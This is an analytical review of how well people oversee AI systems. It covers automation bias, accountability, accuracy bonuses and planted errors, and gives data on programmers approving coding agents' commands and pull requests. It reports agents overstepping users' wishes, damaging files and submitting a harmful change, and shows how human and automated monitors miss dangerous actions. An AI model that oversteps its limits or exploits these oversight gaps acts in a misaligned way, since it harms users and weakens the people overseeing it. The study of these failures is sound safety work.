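Cau and Spano suggest that concrete details help less analytical people resist bad advice, while analytical people study the details and persuade themselves to accept it. If so, an explanation could mislead the reviewers who read it most closely, even as it protects those who least enjoy reading it. This would be the opposite of the usual worry, that explanations help only people who like to think.

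But the result is fragile. It rests on 133 decisions, fewer than one per participant. The difference between the two groups only narrowly reaches statistical significance (*p* = .041), and the fall among low scorers is not significant by itself (*p* = .10).

The paper's own figures also conflict. Its statistical model appears to imply that, in the hiring task, low scorers accepted the wrong advice 81% of the time with a model-centric explanation and 62% with a local one, while high scorers accepted it 67% of the time with a model-centric explanation and 80% with a local one. Both sets of figures show effects in the same direction, but they differ on whether low scorers given local explanations accept one wrong answer in nine or six in ten, which would matter a great deal to a designer.

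Neither of the original experiments found that people with a high need for cognition did better. The maze and meal experiments also did not establish that this trait changes how much people benefit from explanations or forcing. The crossover is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test in a larger experiment with many more cases where the AI is wrong.

Need for cognition, a taste for mental effort, may matter more when people have to seek out the explanation. This is plausible because the effort is then optional. Cau and Spano cite two experiments by Millecamp and others on music recommendations. Need for cognition changed how explanations affected people's confidence when they had to open the explanations, but not when the explanations were always visible. However, the experiments differed in other ways, and the result concerns confidence in a playlist rather than error detection.

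### How much depends on the person

Peltier and Becker measured the effects of both personal differences and circumstances in the same search task, so the two can be roughly compared. The table below converts their correlations into percentage points of the task score, which is the share of rare targets found minus the share of false alarms. The average score was 40%. Each row about a trait or skill compares someone one standard deviation above average with an average person.

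| Difference | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Targets in half of the displays instead of a tenth | +16 points |
| Better at searching when targets are common | +14 points |
| Better visual working memory | +6 points |
| Better sustained attention on a separate test | +6 points |
| More introverted | +3 points |
| More conscientious | −1 point, indistinguishable from zero |

People differ widely in how well they search. Someone one standard deviation above average scored about 61%, and someone one standard deviation below scored about 19%. Chance explains only about a fifth of this variation. Personality questionnaires don't identify the good searchers. Even introversion, which predicted better detection after controlling for the cognitive tests, made only a small difference.

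How long people searched before giving up predicted their success at finding rare targets better than any test or questionnaire did, with a correlation of 0.79. People who are good at finding common targets also tend to search longer, so their apparent skill may be partly persistence. Review time is a less reliable guide when overseers approve commands, because harmless commands can be quick to recognise.

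Circumstances also had large effects in the other studies. In the 1993 simulator experiment, people detected failures very efficiently or much less efficiently, depending on their other tasks. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, the odds that people followed the AI were about 3.4 times higher when it reported high confidence than low confidence, whereas need for cognition made no detectable difference to accuracy. These studies measured different things, so their results cannot be combined into a single percentage for how much of poor review is due to the person. They suggest that an organisation should look at workload, error rates and repetition before blaming a reviewer's character.

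### Choosing reviewers and adapting explanations to them

Peltier and Becker recommend selecting people for jobs where targets are rare by using short tests, including a search task in which targets are common. In cancer screening, about 0.3% of cases contain a target, so a candidate would have to review about 9,000 cases to encounter 27 targets, but only 54 if half the cases contained one. An organisation hiring people to review an agent's commands could test candidates on a set in which half the commands are dangerous.

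Such a test would identify people who cannot judge the commands. It would be much less likely to identify unmotivated overseers, who will do well while they know they are being tested but do worse after a couple of hundred routine requests. The organisation would have to measure their performance on the job to find them. The search tests also predict performance on letters, which may not carry over to code.

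Selecting overseers for conscientiousness or need for cognition has even less support. The studies give no good reason to expect that either trait would noticeably affect how many errors overseers catch, and applicants have an incentive to give the answers on a hiring questionnaire that will get them the job.

Cau and Spano propose adapting explanations to personality. For example, when the AI is unsure, a system might emphasise local explanations for people who score low on need for cognition and withhold or reframe them for people who score high. On the present evidence, this could easily do harm. If the crossover between low and high scorers was due to chance, the system would be hiding useful information from people based on their answers to six questions. It would also treat a reviewer the same way whether they were fresh or tired.

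Software can adapt to a programmer's circumstances without knowing his personality. It can detect how many requests he has approved in the past hour, whether he is working in another window, and whether he rarely sees a given kind of command. It could then hold a risky request until he has finished what he is doing, or show the facts he needs without making him open them. If the facts appear by default, whether he sees them also depends less on how much he enjoys thinking.

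## Tests of pay, accountability and planted errors

A programmer who loses only $5 when he misses a $500 error has little reason to read explanations, whatever his personality. His employer can raise his stake by making him answer for his decisions, paying him for accuracy, or planting errors and recording which he catches.

### Answering for the result and answering for the check

Much of the early research on accountability used simulated flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew the aid made mistakes and the gauges did not. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and its users missed 2.4 of those six on average, compared with 0.2 for students without an aid. The aid's users also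 followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. They still did better than the other students across all 100 events, because the aid was usually right.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used a similar task to test whether accountability reduces these errors. Students made fewer of them when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they had to answer for their response speed or steering. Accountability therefore seems to work only if it covers the errors it is meant to reduce, so an employer who holds programmers to account for finishing on time should not expect them to read more explanations.

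In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to their performance, possibly because most of them already felt accountable. But pilots double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors if they said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation. This may be because careful pilots are more likely to say they feel accountable.

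The other evidence is limited. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students whom the experimenters held accountable. In a thesis, Wilkins found surprisingly little research on accountability when people work with automation.

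An employer can hold a reviewer accountable for outcomes, such as accuracy, or for process, such as whether he looked at the list of files before approving a deletion. Outcome accountability is weak when errors are rare, because a reviewer who approves everything is nearly always right. An employer can check the process on any item, including those that turned out fine, but a reviewer can follow the process without thinking, as he can with cognitive forcing.

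León, Chiou and Wilkins tested a form of process accountability in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*. They had 40 people manage resources with an AI agent and told half of them to expect to justify their strategy. That half shared more with the agent. Process accountability can therefore change how people work with AI, but this result doesn't show that it helps them catch errors.

### Bonuses for accuracy

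Many experiments on AI advice give people little reason to care about the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all had experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The survey suggests that missing incentives explain much of the bias. Expertise could also explain the pattern, since experts are better at noticing wrong answers.

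Experiments that vary pay but keep the task the same are more informative. A larger bonus reduced overreliance in the maze study, but a bonus had much less effect in a more realistic task. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, in cases where an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Some could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings matched known answers.

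Without AI help, people were right 67.3% of the time without a bonus and 68.9% with a bonus that doubled their pay. People who saw search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time without the bonus and 72.4% with it. The bonus made no statistically significant difference in either group. Showing people evidence they could check improved accuracy more than the bonus did.

The bonus made people spend longer on each sentence. It also improved unaided people's performance from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, which tended to be harder for people too, though this result only just reached significance. But even with the bonus, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. The extra effort seems not to have been enough to overcome a wrong verdict that came with reasons.

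The bonus rule may have weakened the incentive because it required only six ratings. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of reaching the 80% target over six ratings, compared with 19% over 25. A rule based on more ratings would reward care more reliably.

Holstein and colleagues tried paying people for working out their own answers. In their model, a bonus of λ / *P*(H) for each right answer a person reaches independently exactly offsets the temptation to defer to a less accurate AI, where λ is the cost of the person's effort and *P*(H) is the probability that the person is right. If the effort costs $0.25 and the person is right 95% of the time, the bonus is about $0.26.

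An experiment tested the idea with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they could accept the AI's answer or solve it themselves. One group earned 6 pence for any right answer. Another earned 3 pence for a right answer, plus 3 more if they had solved the picture themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the picture themselves and the AI was unsure about it.

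| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Right answers, all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers, pictures on which people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced outright acceptance, but participants admitted that they sometimes chose "solve" just to collect the bonus when they already agreed with the AI. The figures in the second row include these cases as well as people who reached the AI's answer on their own.

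The paper reports that the bonus on every picture lowered accuracy and the targeted bonus raised it, both with high statistical significance. This is hard to accept because the differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the test statistics are roughly ten times larger than groups of 60 people would normally produce for differences that small. The effects on accuracy could easily be chance, but the effect on reliance is large enough to hold despite this problem.

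Holstein and colleagues also cite earlier research in which performance pay improved quality only on tasks where extra effort helps, so a bonus may do little to improve the work of a programmer who cannot judge the commands.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Even well-paid professionals may try less when they think the AI is good. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, averaging $40.25 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 job applications by the applicant's mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from an international skills test. The main analysis covers the last 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

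Some recruiters worked alone. Others each had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. Dell'Acqua told them roughly how accurate their AI was, and measured effort by how long they spent and how often they clicked to reveal more of an application.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10, counting confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |
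| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 |

Recruiters with the better AI in this experiment did not reliably differ from those with the weaker AI when decisions were scored simply as right or wrong (*p* = .52), although summaries often report that better AI made recruiters worse. A difference in performance appears only in the score that also counts confidence, and it is borderline (*p* = .05 or .06, depending on the analysis). The evidence that recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time is much stronger, but they did not reliably click more, so they may have thought longer about the same information.

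Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the better AI were right 74% of the time, when following it would have made them right 85% of the time. Even recruiters who knew their AI was right more than 99% of the time were right in only about 85% of cases because they kept overruling it, so the bigger loss came from rejecting good advice. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the AIs differed in more than the accuracy figures. Dell'Acqua told one group that its AI had made "a few mistakes" and the other that its AI had made "some mistakes", and any of these differences could have affected effort. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result.

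The published figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Recruiters followed the weaker AI about 53% of the time and were right about 75% of the time. These rates imply that they rejected around 95% of its wrong advice and around 30% of its correct advice. That is implausible for people who were right only 72% of the time alone.

A later experiment supports a weaker version of the claim. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people for checking facts with AI predictions of varying confidence. People made less effort when the AI was confident, but the loss was too small to cancel the benefit of better information. The participants were not professionals and the task was different, so this is not a direct replication. Still, the result gives employers little reason to choose a worse AI to keep reviewers attentive.

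### How airports and labelling companies plant errors

Airport screeners have the same problem as overseers, since real bombs almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, he learns that the threat was artificial and examines the bag again without the added image. If he doesn't press it, the system records a miss. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to Broadbent, who in 1964 described similar suggestions for radar operators and factory inspectors.

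In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. If the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Screeners' catch rates on planted images also predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. An earlier study had found this link in one dataset but not in another.

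This is good evidence that planted threats can measure vigilance, but it does not establish that they improve vigilance. At this airport, planted threats appeared in only 2.9% of bags, so targets remained rare.

Projection also doesn't measure false alarms, so a screener who raised the alarm on every bag would catch every planted threat and score perfectly. Some systems solve this by inserting complete recorded images of bags, including harmless ones, and counting the false alarms.

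Companies that label data for AI training similarly mix known-answer questions, which experts have already labelled, into workers' ordinary tasks without marking them. They use the results to decide on pay, training or further work. The questions can include both right and wrong AI suggestions, so they can measure underreliance as well as overreliance.

Less is known about how planted errors affect reviewers' morale. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) argues that the feedback should motivate screeners, who otherwise almost never find anything, but it relies on research about feedback in general rather than on measurements of screeners' morale. Regular proof that he can catch errors might encourage a programmer, but he might also resent an employer who keeps trying to fool him.

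### How many planted errors it takes

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 items a day, five days a week, and 0.5% of them are wrong. That makes five real errors a day and 25 a week. If *p* is the share of errors he catches and *m* the margin of error, the number of known errors needed for a 95% confidence interval is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

The table uses *p* = 50%, which requires the most errors. It treats the errors as independent and equally hard.

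| Margin | Planted errors needed in a week | Per day | Share of all items | Working days until real errors supply as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±20 points | 25 | 5 | 0.5% | 5 |
| ±10 points | 97 | about 20 | 2% | 20 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 77 | 7% | 77 |

Twenty planted errors a day are within the range airports use and would take up about ten minutes of an eight-hour day. Measuring an overseer's score to within 5 points would take 37 minutes a day, which is a lot for one person. If he actually catches 80% of errors, 62 planted errors a week are enough to measure his score to within 10 points.

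The comparison with real errors is too generous because it assumes that somebody knows about all of them. A reviewer who catches 80% leaves five errors a week among nearly 5,000 approved items. A colleague who rechecked 500 of those at random would find an average of half an error a week, and none in most weeks. Needless rejections are much easier to count, because the colleague only has to recheck the few items the reviewer rejected.

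A weekly score also gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch each kind of error. If the 97 planted errors cover ten kinds, the margin of error for each kind is about 31 percentage points. An employer who only wants to know whether review works could plant ten errors a week for each of ten reviewers and estimate the team's average. Judging individuals takes longer. By the standard formula that Buser and colleagues used, if 100 planted images per screener give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.9 takes almost 400. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when scores have consequences for the individual.

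### How the incentives go wrong

Paying for caught errors encourages needless rejections. Suppose the employer pays $5 for every error caught, and the reviewer sees 20 planted and five real errors among 1,020 items. By rejecting everything, he earns $125 a day without reading anything. A charge of 10 cents for each needless rejection would not stop him, because he would lose only $99.50. A charge of 50 cents would cost him almost $500, so he would earn more by reading. But too high a charge would make him approve doubtful items.

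Another option is to pay the bonus only where human judgement is likely to help. Where the AI was usually better than people, participants in Holstein and colleagues' study accepted its answer outright 73% of the time without a bonus, 30% with a bonus on every picture, and 52% with the targeted bonus. Targeting reduced this harmful drop in acceptance but didn't prevent it.

Penalties for missed errors can make reviewers defensive. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often increases effort and improves decisions, but that people may decide worse when they try to anticipate what someone else will prefer. A programmer who fears blame can send every unfamiliar command to his supervisor. If he passes on 5% of 1,000 commands a day, she receives 50, nearly all harmless, and soon has the same reason as he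 does to stop reading. Judging him on whether he checked reasonably, and not only on the outcome, should make escalation less tempting. Including items known to be harmless would show whether he escalates too much. Both remedies are plausible, but the accountability experiments did not test them.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra work. An employer who requires a written reason for every rejection, but none for an approval, creates a similar disincentive.

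Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection*, 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and their ratings imply that 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto a bag. A screener could therefore raise his score by looking for images that seem unrealistic instead of looking for threats.

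Better planting can reduce this problem, as the difference between trays and bags suggests. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied also replaced at least a tenth of its images each year. The link with covert tests shows that scores can remain informative even if some images look fake. For a coding agent, an employer could reuse dangerous commands from past incidents, adapt them to the current task, and have the software block any that reviewers approve. The employer could then ask reviewers to guess which items were planted. If they guess well, their catch rate probably overstates the share of real errors they would catch.

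An employer can blame reviewers for missing errors that they had no time to find. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn careful scrutiny into routine acceptance. A reviewer who must check 1,000 items in eight hours has about 29 seconds for each. If a proper check takes a minute, checking them all would take almost 17 hours, so no bonus or penalty could get the reviewer to do it in eight.

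Planted errors can help settle who is at fault. If a reviewer catches many more when he has no quota, the quota is the problem, and if he catches no more, he may need training or better information. Airports already separate some of these causes. The European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes, however, that little is known about how performance changes over that time. Screeners who miss too many planted threats must retrain and, at many airports, pass a test before they screen again.

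## Logs and experiments from software review

Companies that make coding agents can count what programmers approve and reject in their own projects, but they can seldom count how many bad commands they approved. Two experiments from 2026 planted errors in an agent's work to measure this. Records of code review also show how closely programmers read changes written by colleagues and by AI.

### What programmers approve and reject

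Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its single requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic. In an earlier post, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of single requests. Users may have become less careful between the two posts, the agent may have improved, or Anthropic may have counted approvals differently.

When harmful commands are rare, even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything, so a high approval rate alone shows neither carelessness nor trust. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an interview study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Programmers who had accepted a larger share of suggestions in the past were more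 likely to accept new ones. That could be habit, but some programmers may work on code that AI writes well.

Settings files give a clearer sign that people have stopped reviewing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad as allowing everything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether its percentages for broad rules are of all users or only of those with a rule, so between a quarter and a half of users could have a broad rule. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

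A better explanation in a prompt cannot help a programmer who has switched prompts off. Switching them off can be sensible on a machine that holds nothing valuable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the command's effect clear (a few cases involved both). More informative prompts could have helped directly only in the 31, although they might also have kept some users from switching prompts off. People report damage but not uneventful sessions, so these counts don't measure how often either habit leads to harm.

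### Why plans get more scrutiny than commands

The gap between plans and commands may be due to how much information each gives, rather than to people reading explanations in a better format. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of edited lines give users the most information, whereas most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. A programmer can often tell from a plan that the agent has misunderstood him, but not from a command to run a script.

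But plans differ from commands in more than format. The programmer sees fewer of them, and he has a larger stake in each because a bad plan wastes his own time. Rejecting one is easy because the agent revises it. Plans probably also need changing more often. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands deserved rejection, then by the simple rule for when reading is worthwhile, reading a plan would be worth 13 times as much as reading a command, even with the same stake and the same chance of catching a problem.

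Users can also reject a plan without catching its errors. A programmer may send a plan back because he prefers another library, and overlook the step that deletes his data. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people missed planted errors in plans even after answering questions about them. To isolate the effect of format, a company could plant errors in a set of commands, then show the same commands to some users as raw text and to others as a list of effects.

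Even a clear prompt can be about the wrong thing. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within the folders they were allowed to use but did more than the participants had asked. A programmer who has allowed edits to a folder gets no warning when the agent rewrites a file he wanted left alone. The study suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help him decide which requests to check more closely.

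### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved the command, nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check.

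The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the whole table:

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers added little to the automated check. They caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the check let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so they did worse on the commands where a human reviewer is most useful. Rejecting a command whenever either the tester or the check objected would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

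About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 prompts. This is the most direct measurement so far of approval fatigue in software, and it fits earlier research on habituation to warnings. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

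The company also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Someone who rejects 5% of commands at random will catch 5% of the dangerous ones, so the late-session figure may reflect almost no ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing at stake. Some may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway because a test environment contains nothing worth protecting. A programmer whose only copy of a project is at risk would presumably check commands more closely. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also wanted people to adopt the product it was evaluating.

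An earlier version of the automated check did somewhat worse in a test on real mistakes. It missed 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic had collected in which Claude overstepped what its user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A programmer who is paying attention is well placed to judge whether he approved an action.

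There is also some evidence from real work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But an AI model graded the harm, and users who chose the automated check may have been doing different work. The results support the claim that people catch few dangerous commands when they click through approvals as usual, but 13.6% is not a good estimate of how many a programmer catches when his own files are at risk.

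The automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's attempted actions but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the check did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to judge and leaves less room for the agent's framing. Human reviewers may respond differently, but this result is another reason to show them what a command will do before the agent's reason for running it.

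### Checking without finding the defect

Reviewers may spend longer on finished code than on an approval prompt, which takes a second to answer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people built small Python functions with a coding agent. Each person completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a silent defect that the tests didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

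Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done, so many probably expected a trap. They didn't run extra checks more often in the second round, but the checks they ran were more relevant. They were seldom aware of their failures. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where the silent defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

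Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not one that could expose the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
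| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only six of the 43 failures involved no extra checking. In the largest group, reviewers did something that felt like checking but could not have found the problem. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

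An explanation for a reviewer like this could list which requirements the tests cover and which they don't. An entry such as "Refunds: not tested" takes a second to read and shows the reviewer the one check worth making. The study did not test such a list. The agent that missed refunds might also leave them off the list, so building it from the original task description would be safer.

Ability mattered as well as effort. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share of defects fixed also varied by task, from 8% on one task to 75% on the refund task. One participant said he would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

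A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with failing tests, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). This would fit the idea that one correct task is enough to restore trust, but the second group contained only six people. The paper's totals also imply one more fix than these two groups contain. If it belongs to the second group, the rate there would be 18%. Overall, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. Planting one error a day may therefore not be enough to keep reviewers alert.

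Time on task distinguished successes from failures better than activity did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Fixing a defect also takes time, so the extra five minutes were not all spent checking. Typing speed and cursor movement did not differ reliably, and successful participants spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged reviewers by clicks and keystrokes could easily reward those who miss defects.

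### How programmers review each other's code

On most software teams, a programmer submits a finished set of changes as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it is added to the shared code. The colleague usually has more time than someone answering a permission prompt, and sees every changed line. But review was often superficial even before AI agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found brief discussions, few reviewers and rapid approvals.

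Large changes are harder to review well. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises older studies in which a change's size, spread across files and presentation affected reviewers' workload and how many defects they found. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 developers accepted or rejected short code revisions. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Telling them that an AI had written the revision made no detectable difference.

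That last result conflicts with what reviewers say about themselves. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. If they still had doubts after reviewing, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. They may mean what they say but act differently when they have a long queue. However, the survey asked about whole pull requests, while the experiment used single revisions.

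### When AI writes most of the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer with AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to review. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

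| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Comments therefore covered a smaller share of the pull requests reviewed, as one would expect if each reviewer had a fixed amount of attention to give.

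Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or most of the silent approvals were right. These measures also miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues argue that the results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out a slow one.

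At any given time, reviewers at this company treated AI-written changes with slightly more care than other changes. Allowing for size, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. This difference is compatible with reviewers scrutinising both kinds of code less than they used to.

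### Conflicting evidence from open-source projects

The best evidence that individual reviewers become less careful with experience comes from public projects on GitHub. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. Between the first and second half of their reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. (The rest asked for changes or only commented, so these figures are not comparable with the 97% for permission prompts.) Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

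Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But comments usually point out problems, so a reviewer who finds fewer problems will approve more and comment less, even if he reads just as closely. The researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, and all the main agents received updates that year. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up using the same collection of pull requests, notes that half of reviewers' comments have no more than 11 words, which leaves little text for judging the reviewers' effort.

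Agarwal and colleagues found a trend in the other direction. The share of completed AI-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. Both findings could be true, since projects may have begun to review more of the agents' work while the people doing most of the reviewing grew less strict. In 40% of AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the one who had set the agent to work. Agarwal and colleagues show that AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that person counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as an author checking their own work.

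The choice of projects matters just as much. Duma and colleagues report that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests had no recorded review, but many came from projects with no human-written pull requests to compare them with. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing almost exactly the same share of each. The figures below are calculated from the paper's counts.

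| In projects with both kinds | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person or an AI | 71% | 65% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30% | 31% |
| Human comments that instruct an AI agent | 26% | 2% |
| Other human comments per pull request, leaving out commands to automated tools | 0.43 | 0.74 |

A quarter of reviewers' comments on AI-written changes told an agent to do something, such as fix a failed test, and reviewers left fewer comments of other kinds than they did on human-written changes. These instructions may help explain why pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human-written ones in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which took the extra comments as a sign of more active review. But a reviewer may tell an agent to try again after reading the change carefully or without reading it at all.

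Attentive reviewers still stop serious harm. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected an AI agent's harmful change, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

### Summaries and comments written by AI

Coding agents usually describe their own pull requests, and a hurried reviewer may read only the description. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions that five agents wrote for 33,596 pull requests. Pull requests with more structured descriptions, which used headings and lists, tended to get faster responses from reviewers and to be completed sooner.

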